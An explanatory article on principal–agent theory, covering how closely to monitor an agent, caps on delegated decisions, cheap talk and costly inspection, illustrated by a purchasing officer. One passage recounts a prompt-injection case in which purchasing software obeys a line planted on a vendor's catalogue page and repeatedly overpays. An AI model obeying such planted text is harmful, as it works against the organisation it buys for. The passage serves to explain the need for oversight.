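# How closely to oversee an agent: optimal monitoring and the options between delegation and full review

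## What does a principal choose when it decides how closely to oversee an agent?

Principal–agent theory is the branch of economics that studies decisions one party makes on behalf of another. The principal is the party the decisions are for, and it chooses how to oversee them. The agent is the person, firm or AI system that makes or proposes them. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that "involves delegating some decision making authority to the agent". They had shareholders and company managers in mind, but pointed out that the same problem exists in universities, cooperatives, unions and government bodies, and at every level of management inside a firm.

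Suppose a manager at a manufacturing company oversees a purchasing officer who compares quotes, picks suppliers and places orders. He knows things about each order that she does not, such as which supplier delivers late and how soon the warehouse will run out. These facts make up the case (economists call it the agent's "type" or the "state"), and they are his private information because only he has them. His preferences may also differ slightly from hers. For example, he may prefer the premium brand because nobody complains to him about its quality and the money comes out of her budget. His bias is the gap between the action he prefers and the one she would prefer if she had the same information.

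Private information and bias cause problems only when the officer has both. The manager could leave every order to an unbiased officer, though he might still make honest mistakes, and she could write the orders herself if he knew nothing she didn't.

The principal can check a decision, which means spending time or money to learn whether it was right. Here, she could telephone other suppliers, read the specification or ask the workshop what it needed. In the literature, a check is also called an audit, an inspection or verification. Monitoring intensity is the amount of checking she does, either the share of orders she looks at or the effort she puts into each one.

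Oversight also depends on whether the principal does what she has announced. Suppose she tells the officer that she will check every tenth order. He takes care, his orders turn out well, and checking them starts to seem like a waste of time. If she starts skipping checks and he notices, the announcement gives him less reason to take care. Commitment is the principal's ability to stick to an announced rule when breaking it would later suit her. Some models assume that she has this ability and others that she lacks it, which can change the optimal amount of checking.

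The principal is trying to keep down the total cost of the agency relationship. Jensen and Meckling divided this cost into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding" (whatever he pays to guarantee good behaviour or to compensate her for bad), and the residual loss, which is the money she loses because some decisions still differ from those that would have served her best. Monitoring, as they define it, includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as checking. A manager who minimises the total will let some bad orders stand, because finding them would cost more than they do.

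### The options between delegation and full review

The manager's options range from delegation, where the officer's decision stands without a check, to full review, where the manager checks every order before it goes out. Dividing a decision into steps helps show the options in between. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguished four steps: initiation (someone proposes an order), ratification (someone approves it), implementation (the order goes out) and monitoring (someone measures how the decision-maker performed and hands out rewards). They called initiation and implementation, which usually fall to the same person, "decision management", and they called ratification and monitoring "decision control".

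Fama and Jensen argued that organisations whose decision-makers bear little of the financial result survive by keeping control separate from management. The knowledge needed to make a good decision is often hard to pass on, so it makes sense to let the person who has it propose the decision and carry it out, while someone else approves it or reviews the results. A manager can therefore check a decision before it takes effect or afterwards.

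*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rulebook for managers in federal agencies, makes the same distinction. GAO calls a control preventive if it aims to avoid an unintended result before it occurs, and detective if it aims to discover and correct one afterwards. A supervisor's approval before a payment is preventive, while a review of payments already made is detective. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they are generally more cost-efficient, and warns that the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how quickly correction follows. This default is sensible when money is hard to get back, but less obviously right when a firm can cancel a purchasing officer's orders free of charge the next day, because checking orders in advance delays the good ones too.

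Timing is one way to sort the options. The other is who starts the check.

| Arrangement | Who starts the check | When the check comes | What the principal looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Nobody | Never | Nothing |
| Audit trail | The principal, if something gives her cause | After the decision takes effect | The records of the cases she picks |
| Sampled review | The principal, at random or by a rule | Before or after | A share of decisions |
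| Escalation | The agent | Before the decision takes effect | The cases the agent passes up |
| Full review | The principal | Before the decision takes effect | Every decision |

In sampled review, the manager can pick orders without knowing anything about them. Escalation uses the officer's knowledge of which orders are difficult, so it depends on his willingness to admit when an order is difficult. An audit trail records what the agent decided and why. It makes a later check possible but is not itself a check, and it is worth little if nobody reads it.

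Most workplaces combine these options. The officer might place small orders alone, ask permission above a spending limit (a cap with an escape clause), file his quotes for every order, and expect the manager to check a few files each month.

### The simplest cost model, and why its answer is all or nothing

How much should she check? Let a check cost c, and let an unchecked decision do expected harm h, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what a mistake costs. Assume for the moment that a check finds every mistake in time to put it right. If the manager checks a share s of the orders, her cost per order is

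cs + h(1 − s).

This is a straight line in s, because every extra check adds c and removes h. It is therefore best to check every order if h is larger than c, and none if c is larger. Checking only some of the orders never beats the better of these two options.

Suppose an officer places 1,000 orders, a check costs 2 and a mistake costs 100. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss from an unchecked order, h, is 1. Checking nothing costs 1,000 in mistakes, checking everything costs 2,000 in the manager's time, and checking half costs 1,500 in total, so the manager should check none. With an error rate of 5%, h is 5 and the same three policies cost 5,000, 2,000 and 3,500, so she should check them all. Checking every order becomes the better policy once the error rate exceeds 2%, which is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a mistake.

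Factory inspectors have long known this result. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called it the all-or-none rule. It pays to check everything if the error rate is higher than the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed error, and to check nothing if it is lower. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair once it was inside a set, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing lost the firm nearly 30 cents a circuit, or almost $18 on each 60-circuit television. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so the break-even rate was 1 in 2,000. About 1 transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so the store should have checked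 every one, although the same error rate would not have justified testing the circuits.

The rule also holds when checks are imperfect. If the manager's check finds only half of the officer's mistakes, each check removes h/2 instead of h, and the error rate at which the switch occurs rises from 2% to 4%. The line is still straight, so the best answer is still at one end of it.

In practice, however, the manager has to know the error rate, and if she checks nothing she will not find out that it has risen from 1% to 5%. SPC for Excel makes this point about suppliers, where "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. So even where the arithmetic favours delegation, a small sample is worth checking to measure the error rate, though it will catch few mistakes.

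### When checking some decisions beats checking all or none

Real organisations check a portion of what their agents do, and this is not always a mistake, because the assumptions behind the straight line often fail. Checking only a portion can be best if the agent responds to being checked, if cases differ in ways the principal can see, if extra checking brings diminishing returns, or if unchecked errors compound.

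**The agent responds.** An officer's error rate, unlike a circuit's defect rate, may depend on whether anyone checks the work. If he takes more care because the manager might open any order, random checks on a few orders also improve the ones she never opens. She then can't treat the error rate as given, because it depends partly on her own policy.

**The manager can see which orders are riskier.** Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 orders are repeat orders with an error rate of 1%, and the other 100 go to new suppliers and have an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is 1.4%, below the 2% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so a manager who saw only the average would check nothing and lose 1,400. If she checks only the new-supplier orders, she spends 200 on checks and loses 900 to mistakes, a total of 1,100. She now checks a tenth of the orders, but within each group she still checks either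 every order or none.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that do delegated work, applies the same reasoning to a fixed review budget. A code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module has less time for the fragile one, so review should go where it improves quality most instead of being spread evenly. All of this requires the manager to tell the groups apart before she checks. If only the officer can tell which orders are risky, she has to get that information from him, and he may have reasons to withhold it.

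**Extra checking has diminishing returns.** The straight line holds only if the last check of the month costs the same as the first. But reviewers tire, and they tend to do the easy checks first. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and then verify the result. One of the verification costs it considers is s + s²/2, where s is the amount of verification, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Doubled to fit the purchasing case, this makes the first check cost 2 and the last one 4. At an error rate of 3%, checking nothing costs 3 per order, and so does checking everything. Checking half costs 2.75, the lowest of any share. The best share to check now rises steadily from nothing at an error rate of 2% to everything at 4%, instead of jumping from nothing to everything at 2%.

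Even with rising costs, some choices in the same model can change abruptly. The worker also decides whether to delegate the task at all, and a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can switch the best option between doing the task oneself, delegating with verification and delegating without it.

A rule of thumb for the whole oversight budget also relies on diminishing returns. Gordon and Loeb (2002) showed that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it guards against. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) apply this result to AI agents in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, concluding that an organisation should spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling what its agents do. The purchasing case shows how much this limit depends on the assumptions. With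 a 5% error rate and constant checking costs, full review is the cheapest policy even though it spends 2 to prevent an expected loss of 5, which is 40% and so above the limit.

### Errors that compound

The same book gives a worked example of how errors compound. It also involves a purchasing agent, in this case software that a manufacturer allows to reorder supplies worth up to 50,000 rupees an order. A vendor's catalogue page contains a line of text instructing the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The software follows the instruction and buys at 20% above the market price forty times before the monthly review. A clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order, but the software repeats the error in every order that the page influences.

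To capture this, Darapaneni and colleagues let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews and write the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of review. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, which would be ha if errors did not compound. The factor (1 + βa) increases this harm as the unreviewed share, a, grows, and β sets how strongly errors compound. If β is 1.5 and nothing is reviewed, each action does 2.5 times the harm it would do alone.

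The best share follows from comparing what one more unreviewed action saves with what it adds. It saves a review, c. It adds h(1 + 2βa), where the 2 appears because the extra action both suffers from the errors already in circulation and feeds the others. Setting the two equal gives

a* = (c − h)/(2βh).

The formula applies when its result lies between 0 and 1. If h is at least c, the principal should review everything. If β is zero, there is no compounding, so the line is straight again and the best choice is again to review everything or nothing.

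With β = 1.5, the book correctly gives the best unreviewed share as 0.08 for a medium-stakes agent, whose harm per action is 0.8 of the cost of a review, and zero for a high-stakes agent, whose harm exceeds that cost. For a low-stakes agent, it gives 0.78 and describes the harm as a third of the review cost, but 0.78 corresponds to a ratio of 0.3; at exactly a third, the formula gives 0.67. The book also states that full autonomy is not optimal even when harm is below the review cost. Under its own formula, however, the principal should review nothing once the ratio of harm to review cost, h/c, falls to 1/(1 + 2β), which is 0.25 in these examples, even if harm compounds.

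Compounding of this strength overturns the earlier advice about the purchasing officer. Without compounding, when each check cost 2 and the error rate was 1%, the manager did best to check nothing, at a cost of 1 per order. With β = 1.5, checking nothing costs 2.50 per order and full review costs 2.00. The best policy is to leave a third of the orders unreviewed, which costs 1.83, only slightly less than full review. Misjudging β can cost the manager much more than this policy saves. If she reviews two-thirds of the orders and errors turn out not to compound, she pays 1.67 per order instead of the 1.00 she would have paid by checking nothing.

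Errors can also build up when agents pass work along a chain. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover loses 3% of what the principal intended, five agents in a row lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs the errors, which would be the purpose of a check in the middle of the chain.

This model is conceptual. The paper describes its parameters as "not estimated anywhere" and says the field first needs to measure, in a real deployment, the harm per unreviewed action and how far errors spread. The model also leaves out when the review happens, although the delay caused most of the damage in the story of the forty orders. If somebody had looked at the end of the first day, the same bad page would have spoiled only an order or two. The principal therefore partly controls β, since she can lower it by reviewing sooner without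 reviewing more.

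## When is it better to hand over a decision than to keep it?

Suppose for now that the manager cannot check anything. She can write every order herself, let the purchasing officer write them, or let him write them within limits she sets in advance. If she keeps the decision, she loses the use of his information, but if she hands it over, the orders will reflect his bias as well as his information. Delegation theory compares these two losses to find which limits leave the principal best off.

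The theory also rules out payments that depend on what the agent decides. Amador and Bagwell (2013) point out in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* that this is realistic in many settings. Legal rules may keep a regulator from paying a monopolist according to the prices it sets, and governments rarely settle trade disputes in cash.

The economist Bengt Holmström defined the problem in 1977. The principal announces a set of permitted actions, and the agent, who knows the case, picks the one he likes best. If the set holds a single action, the principal has in effect kept the decision, and if it holds every action, she has delegated fully. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that the more general problem of designing a contract comes down to choosing this set if the principal cannot promise payments that depend on the decision.

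### A running case: how much to order

Suppose the officer decides each month how much of an item to buy. An order of 1 is a normal month's supply. The right order depends on facts that only he knows, and it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. He always wants 0.12 more than the right amount, because people blame him for shortages but not for full shelves. The manager's loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.1 gives her a loss of 0.01 and an error of 0.2 gives her a loss of 0.04.

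If she keeps the decision, her best choice is to order the average amount, 1, every month. Her expected loss is the average squared distance between the right order and its mean, which is the variance. For a quantity spread evenly over a range of width 1, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she delegates fully, every order is too large by 0.12, so her loss is 0.12², or 0.0144. Delegating therefore cuts her expected loss by more than four-fifths.

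The same comparison works for any spread of cases. A principal who has to choose blind does best with the average action and loses the variance of the right action, while a principal who delegates loses the square of the bias. Delegation is therefore better whenever

(bias)² < variance of the right action.

In the running case, the manager should prefer full delegation to keeping the decision as long as the officer's bias is below 0.289, the standard deviation of the right order. The case for delegating is therefore stronger when the right order is harder to predict. If it varied only between 0.9 and 1.1, its standard deviation would be 0.058, and the manager should set the order herself even though the officer still knows more than she does.

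The rule assumes that the agent knows the right action exactly. If he has only a good estimate, his remaining uncertainty reduces the principal's payoff by the same amount whether or not she delegates, so it doesn't affect her choice. She should then compare the squared bias with only the part of the variance that his information removes.

### Why not just ask him?

Delegation only works if the manager commits to letting the officer's orders stand, even when she knows they are slightly too large. If she kept the final decision and he ordered 0.92, she could work out that the right amount is 0.80 and cut the order. But once he expected the cut, he would ask for more, and she could no longer infer what he knows from his requests.

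Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of "cheap talk", in which an informed party can send messages but prove nothing, shows how much she loses without this commitment. With a bias of 0.12, the most the officer can credibly tell her is whether the right order is above or below 0.76. She then orders the average for the group he reports, which is 0.63 for "low" and 1.13 for "high". When the right order is exactly 0.76, he wants 0.88, halfway between her two orders, so he has no reason to lie on either side of the line. Her expected loss is 0.035, less than half the loss from deciding blind but more than twice the loss from full delegation.

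At this small bias, the decision-maker and the informed party are both better off talking than not talking, but this can change with larger conflicts of interest. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, Melumad and Shibano showed in 1991 that when interests diverge substantially, communication without payments benefits the decision-maker and hurts the informed party.

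### Why a cap is usually the best rule

The manager can do better than full delegation by setting a maximum order, since the officer always wants too much. He then orders the amount he wants, or the maximum if he wants more.

A small increase in the cap changes only the orders that are at the cap. It helps her when the right order is above the cap and hurts her when it is below, so the best cap equals the average right order when it binds. A cap of k binds when the right order is above k − 0.12. The average right order in those cases is halfway between k − 0.12 and 1.5, which is (k + 1.38)/2. Setting this equal to k gives a cap of 1.38.

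The cap binds when the right order is between 1.26 and 1.5, which is 24% of cases. In these cases, the actual order ranges from 0.12 too high to 0.12 too low, and the average loss is 0.0048. In the other 76%, the loss is still 0.0144. The average loss across all cases is therefore 0.0121, 16% less than under full delegation. Most of the gain comes from handing over the decision, and the cap adds a modest improvement.

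Caps matter more when the bias is larger. For any bias b up to 0.5, the best cap in this case is 1.5 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

| Bias | Loss if the principal keeps the decision | Loss under full delegation | Best cap | Loss under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.0144 | 1.38 | 0.0121 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 1.3 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 1.2 | 0.054 |
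| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 1.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 1.0 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, a manager who had to choose between full delegation and keeping the decision would keep it. Delegating with a cap of 1.2 instead would cut her loss by about a third. The best cap falls to 1, the amount she would have ordered herself, only when the bias reaches 0.5. At that bias or above, the officer's knowledge is of no use to her.

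A cap can also be too tight. With a bias of 0.12, a cap of 1.26 does no better than no cap, and a lower one does worse. Setting the cap too high is safer than setting it too low. A cap of 1.5, the largest order that is ever right, still brings half the possible gain. A minimum order would only hurt, because it would push up the orders of an officer who already orders too much.

Holmström mostly assumed that the permitted set would be a single unbroken range (economists call this "interval delegation"), though he proved in one example with squared losses that no other set could do better. Alonso and Matouschek later found exactly when a single range is best for squared losses in general, and showed that it is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Amador and Bagwell extended the result to many other kinds of preferences. Where the agent always wants more than the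 principal and the disagreement depends only on the action, they found that a cap is best in a broad range of settings under two conditions, both of which the running case meets. High cases must be at least as common as low ones, and the agent's payoff must never curve more than twice as sharply as the principal's.

They also let the principal attach wasteful paperwork to some actions, such as making an officer fill in a long set of forms before he can exceed the normal limit. The paperwork might discourage him from asking for more than he needs, but it takes up his time and the principal's. It is not worth using under the conditions that the running case meets. If the principal could make payments without much waste, however, she could improve on a simple cap.

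Caps are also common in practice. The economist Kleiner notes that researchers have used the theory to explain managers' spending caps, regulators' price ceilings and maximum tariffs in trade agreements. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to raise a tariff above an agreed level, and many of them charge less than that. In Amador and Bagwell's model of these agreements, a government under strong pressure from its own industry charges the maximum and one under weak pressure stays below it, just as the officer stays below his cap in 76% of cases. The unused room is large enough that, by one estimate they cite, world trade would fall by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the permitted maximum. The model shows that unused room under a cap need not mean that the cap is too high, although its match with practice does not prove that governments chose caps for the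 reasons in the model.

Many real caps also have an escape clause, a case that Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, analysed.

### Why gaps in the permitted range usually hurt

A manager could also ban orders in the middle of the range. Suppose she bans everything between 0.9 and 1.1. If the right order is 0.86, the officer would like 0.98 but goes down to 0.9, which is too high by 0.04 instead of 0.12. But if the right order is 0.90, he would like 1.02 and goes up to 1.1, which is too high by 0.20. The average loss over these two cases is 0.0208, compared with 0.0144 without the ban. In general, the officer moves down as often as he moves up, so the ban leaves his average bias unchanged and only adds spread to his orders. In the running case, a gap of width w adds w³/12 to the expected loss.

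A gap could pay if the officer moved down much more often than he moved up, which would require low cases to be far more common than slightly higher ones. Alonso and Matouschek's condition makes this precise. It uses a quantity that they call the backward bias, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) states as

T(θ) = G(θ) × (the agent's preferred action at θ − the principal's average ideal action in cases up to θ),

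where θ is the case and G(θ) is the share of cases at or below it. If T is strictly convex, meaning that its slope keeps rising, the best permitted set has no gaps. In the running case, T = x²/2 + 0.12x, where x is the distance of the right order above 0.5, and its slope rises steadily.

With a constant bias b, the condition fails only where the frequency of cases falls at a proportional rate above 1/b. For a bias of 0.12, the frequency would have to halve each time the right order rose by 0.083, or about twelve times between 0.5 and 1.5. Few purchasing departments can have demand like that, and a smaller bias would require an even steeper fall. Similarly, *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds that when a principal deals with a long series of agents and the bias is small, a threshold rule is best for almost all distributions of cases.

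A gap in the permitted range can help if the agent adjusts too little. An officer who dislikes unusual orders might move only a quarter as far from 1 as he should, ordering 0.9 when 0.6 is right and 1.1 when 1.4 is right. If the manager lets him choose freely, her average loss is 0.047 per order. If she forbids everything between 0.75 and 1.25, he has to pick a side, he picks the correct one, and her average loss falls to 0.021. Melumad and Shibano found a case in which a gap is best, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) later gave more general conditions for allowing two ranges with a gap between them. Gaps may also give an agent more reason to inform himself before he decides.

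### Handing over every kind of decision

So far, the manager has handed over one kind of decision, and she knew its spread. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when a principal would be willing to hand over any kind of decision. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

If an agent shares the principal's goals and differs from her only in his beliefs, delegating to him is at least as good as choosing for herself in every possible decision if and only if she "totally trusts" him, as Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any number t, if she learned only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she would also expect X to be at least t.

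Unless the manager totally trusts the officer, there is some decision she should not hand over to him. Suppose she knows that he is a pessimist about deliveries: when he expects a delay of at least ten days, the actual delay averages seven. A courier offers to prevent any delay for what ten days of delay would cost the company. The officer accepts whenever he expects a delay of at least ten days, so the company pays for ten days to save an average of seven. The manager would do better to ban the courier, so she should not hand over this decision. The same construction works for any quantity on which she would discount his opinion.

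A principal can have total trust in an agent who is uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, the world is in one of two states, which the principal thinks are equally likely. The agent gives the true state a probability of 80% if it is the first and 90% if it is the second. A correct bet on the state wins 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The principal expects to gain nothing by betting herself, while the agent always bets on the true state and gains 1.

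If the agent's goals also differ from hers, the condition is much harder to meet. Herrmann and colleagues prove that she can be willing to delegate everything only if, whenever she would strictly prefer one option to another after learning his beliefs and goals, he prefers it too. The purchasing officer fails this test even though his bias is small, because there will always be some decisions where the variance of the right answer is below 0.0144.

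This argument is strong against unlimited delegation but weak against delegation in general. The paper gives an example in which the principal will face a single bet on rain at unknown odds. The agent puts the chance of rain at 60% on days when it always rains and at 40% on days when it never does. He is badly underconfident, and at some odds he will turn down a bet that the principal would want to take if she knew his opinion. Even so, he never does worse than she would alone, so she should let him decide. Finally, the paper considers an agent who can do things the principal cannot and who therefore faces different decisions. Whether to delegate then depends on how well each would do on average over the problems they would face, and a capable agent can be the better choice even if his goals differ somewhat from hers.

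### Choosing a rule without knowing which cases are likely

The cap of 1.38 relied on the right order being equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. In a new line of business, the manager may have no idea how often each order will be the right one. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the rule that keeps her loss smallest in the worst case.

If she has to fix the permitted set in advance, she should again either delegate fully or fix the action herself. On a range of width 1, she should delegate if the bias is at most 0.5 and otherwise fix the action in the middle of the range. Any rule that responds to the agent's information exposes her to his whole bias in some case, so partial limits cannot improve on full delegation by this standard.

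A cap need not increase the manager's worst-case loss, however. Under the cap of 1.38, the officer's order is never more than 0.12 too high or too low, so her worst-case loss is 0.0144, the same as under full delegation. Even if she sets the cap because she wrongly believes that all cases are equally likely, no other fixed rule could guarantee her a smaller maximum loss.

The principal can lower her worst-case loss by choosing at random which set of actions to permit. In an example from He and colleagues, the right action lies between 0 and 1, the agent's bias is 0.5, and the best rule without randomization has a worst-case loss of 0.25. Suppose the principal instead fixes the action at 0.25 with probability one-third and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1. The fixed action does badly when the right action is high and the range does badly when it is low, so mixing them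 evens out the losses and reduces the worst case to 0.1875.

The best random rule has a low default action that is always available, a gap just above it where every action is forbidden, and above the gap a range whose ends the principal draws at random. When the right action is low, a biased agent would like to go slightly above the default. Because those actions are forbidden, he stays at the default until the right action is high enough to make the jump worthwhile. Similarly, a university dean might let a department make a standard salary offer and allow a much higher range for an exceptional candidate.

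This rule is more useful when the conflict of interest is large. For a bias of 0.5, it lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.167. For the purchasing officer's bias of 0.12, it lowers the loss only from 0.01440 to 0.01439, so the manager can ignore random limits. The rule remains best if she knows only an upper bound on the bias. But this result assumes that she knows nothing about how likely the cases are. In related models where the principal knows the average right action, the best rules again use unbroken ranges.

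### When the agent may lie about what he has found

In the running case, the officer chose a quantity, but often he has to find and propose something, such as a supplier. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, studied an agent who looks at a fixed number of options and proposes one. If the principal accepts any proposal whose value to her meets a well-chosen minimum, she can expect at least half of what she would get by examining all the options herself. This holds however much the agent's interests differ from hers, and she does not need to know what he gets from each option.

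The result assumes that the principal can see what the proposed option is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent can lie about an option's value, and the principal has to pay to inspect it. She can inspect as many options as she likes, or take one without inspecting it.

Neither delegating nor inspecting alone is reliably close to the best policy. Suppose one of 100 suppliers is worth 100 to the company, the others are worth nothing, and each inspection costs 2. If the manager searches alone, she should expect to spend about 101 on inspections, which is more than the good supplier is worth. If she picks one at random without inspecting it, her expected gain is 1. But if the officer knows which supplier is good and she promises to take his proposal only if it passes inspection, she pays for one inspection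 and ends up with 98. Suppose instead that every supplier is worth about 50 and an inspection costs 60. Inspecting the officer's proposal would then lose her money, while taking any supplier uninspected would bring her about 50.

If consulting the agent costs nothing, however, the better of two simple policies always gets at least a third of the best possible result. One is to inspect the agent's proposal and accept it if it clears a threshold. The other is to ignore the agent and take the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that no policy can be worth more than the highest expected value of any single option plus the expected value of the best option after subtracting its inspection cost. Taking an option uninspected secures all of the first amount, and the threshold policy secures at least half of the second, so the best possible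 result is at most three times what the better policy gets.

In general, no simple policy can guarantee more than this third, but the guarantee rises to a half if every inspection costs the same. Both figures are for the worst case, and a manager can usually expect to do better. The comparison between the two policies is more useful in practice, and it depends on whether the cost of an inspection is small relative to the differences between the options.

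### Handing over purchasing in Punjab

In *The allocation of authority in organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat tested what happens when purchasing officers get more authority. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, where officers in public bodies buy everyday goods such as paper and pens. The Accountant General's office has to approve these purchases before the government pays for them.

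The researchers randomly assigned 600 procurement officers in 26 districts to four groups: one received more autonomy, one could earn bonuses for good purchasing, one had both and one had neither. Autonomy meant moving authority from the monitors to the officers. Officers got more cash to spend without prior approval, and monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone had little effect on average. Autonomy lowered prices most where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, while bonuses worked only where the monitor did not cause delays. A bonus gives an officer a reason to find a better price, but that is of little use if the monitor is holding up the purchase. Autonomy lets the officer avoid such delays, so it helps little where there are none.

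The experiment did not measure the officers' bias, so it cannot directly test the rule about squared bias and variance. But it shows that whatever the officers did with their extra freedom cost less than the approvals it replaced. The theory also assumes that the alternative to delegation is a principal who decides in her own interest, but in Punjab the alternative was a second agent with his own habits. The case for trusting the officer was strongest where this second agent performed worst.

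*Autonomy*, a VoxDev summary for general readers, concludes that elaborate approval before purchase "is probably doing more harm than good" in many places, and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. It warns that the long-run effects could differ, because jobs with more autonomy might attract dishonest officers, though they might also improve the quality of supervision. The 9% comes from everyday goods, where it is fairly easy to tell if a price is too high. Officers who buy hospital equipment or building works have more room to hide a bad purchase, and the same freedom could cost the government more there.

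## Can closer monitoring make an agent less useful?

So far, the purchasing officer has had his knowledge without any effort. In practice, he has to ring suppliers, read test reports and ask the workshop what went wrong last time. How hard he looks depends on what he expects the manager to do with his findings. If she is likely to look into the matter herself and pick a different supplier, he searches less because his work would often be wasted. Closer monitoring can then leave her with an officer who knows less, an effect that the earlier comparison of checks and mistakes left out.

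### Formal and real authority

The standard model of this problem is in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has to sign every purchase order has formal authority. But if she knows nothing about the suppliers, she does best to sign whatever the purchasing officer gives her, so he has real authority.

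In the model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. Suppose the principal is a manager, the agent is an officer, and the projects are suppliers for a new machine. At the start, all the suppliers look alike to both of them. The best one for the manager would bring her a profit of B. The best one for the officer, which may be the same supplier, would bring him a private benefit of b, perhaps because it saves him trouble or helps his career. If his favourite is chosen, she receives αB on average, where α is the congruence between them and is above 0 and at most 1. If her favourite is chosen, he receives βb on average. Some suppliers are so bad that neither would choose one without knowing more. The officer's wage is fixed, so the manager cannot pay him for good choices.

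Both then decide how much effort to put into investigating the suppliers. At a cost to her of g<sub>P</sub>(E), the manager learns everything with probability E, the monitoring intensity, and otherwise learns nothing. The same holds for the officer, with probability e, which measures his initiative, and a cost to him of g<sub>A</sub>(e). Each further increase in either probability costs more than the last.

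If the manager has formal authority and finds out about the suppliers, she picks her favourite and doesn't need the officer. If only the officer finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than buying nothing. If neither finds out, they buy nothing. Their expected payoffs are

u<sub>P</sub> = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g<sub>P</sub>(E) for the manager, and

u<sub>A</sub> = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g<sub>A</sub>(e) for the officer.

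Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This gives two conditions, in which g′ stands for the cost of the last bit of effort:

(1 − αe)B = g′<sub>P</sub>(E)

(1 − E)b = g′<sub>A</sub>(e).

The left side of the manager's condition is what she gains by being informed, which is B minus the αeB she could expect from relying on the officer. She therefore monitors more when the stakes are higher, when his interests are further from hers, and when he is less likely to have found anything. The officer's knowledge matters only if she has none, which happens with probability 1 − E, and it then brings him b. When E goes up, his search makes a difference less often, so e goes down. β does not appear in his condition because what he gets when she decides is the same whether or not he has searched.

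### An example in which every bit of monitoring hurts

Suppose B and b are both 1, α is 0.8, and the costs are 0.6E² for the manager and e²/2 for the officer. Her condition becomes 1 − 0.8e = 1.2E and his becomes 1 − E = e. Both hold only when E and e are 0.5. The manager is informed half the time, which brings her 0.5. In another quarter of cases only the officer is informed, which brings her 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Her monitoring costs 0.15, which leaves her with 0.55.

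If she could commit to never looking, the officer would search until he was certain to find his favourite, and she would get 0.8 without spending anything. No level between 0 and 0.5 would give her more. Committing to E = 0.25, for example, would give her 0.66.

She cannot simply promise not to investigate, though. If he believed her and searched fully, she would gain by investigating a little, because his favourite is worth only 0.8 to her and hers is worth 1. Her best choice would be to investigate with probability 0.17, which would raise her payoff from 0.80 to just under 0.82. Once he expects this, he cuts his own effort to 0.83. Investigating is then more worthwhile, so she raises her probability to 0.28, he drops to 0.72, and they continue until both reach 0.5. Her payoff is then 0.25 lower than if she could have bound herself not to investigate.

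The model predicts that closer monitoring reduces initiative even among agents who do not object to it. If β is also 0.8, the officer gets 0.525 when she monitors and 0.5 when she leaves everything to him. He is slightly better off with monitoring because she does half of his work and her choice usually suits him fairly well.

How much she loses depends on congruence. The table keeps the same costs, takes β to be equal to α, and changes nothing else.

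| Congruence (α) | Monitoring (E) | Initiative (e) | Manager's payoff | Her payoff if she could commit not to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

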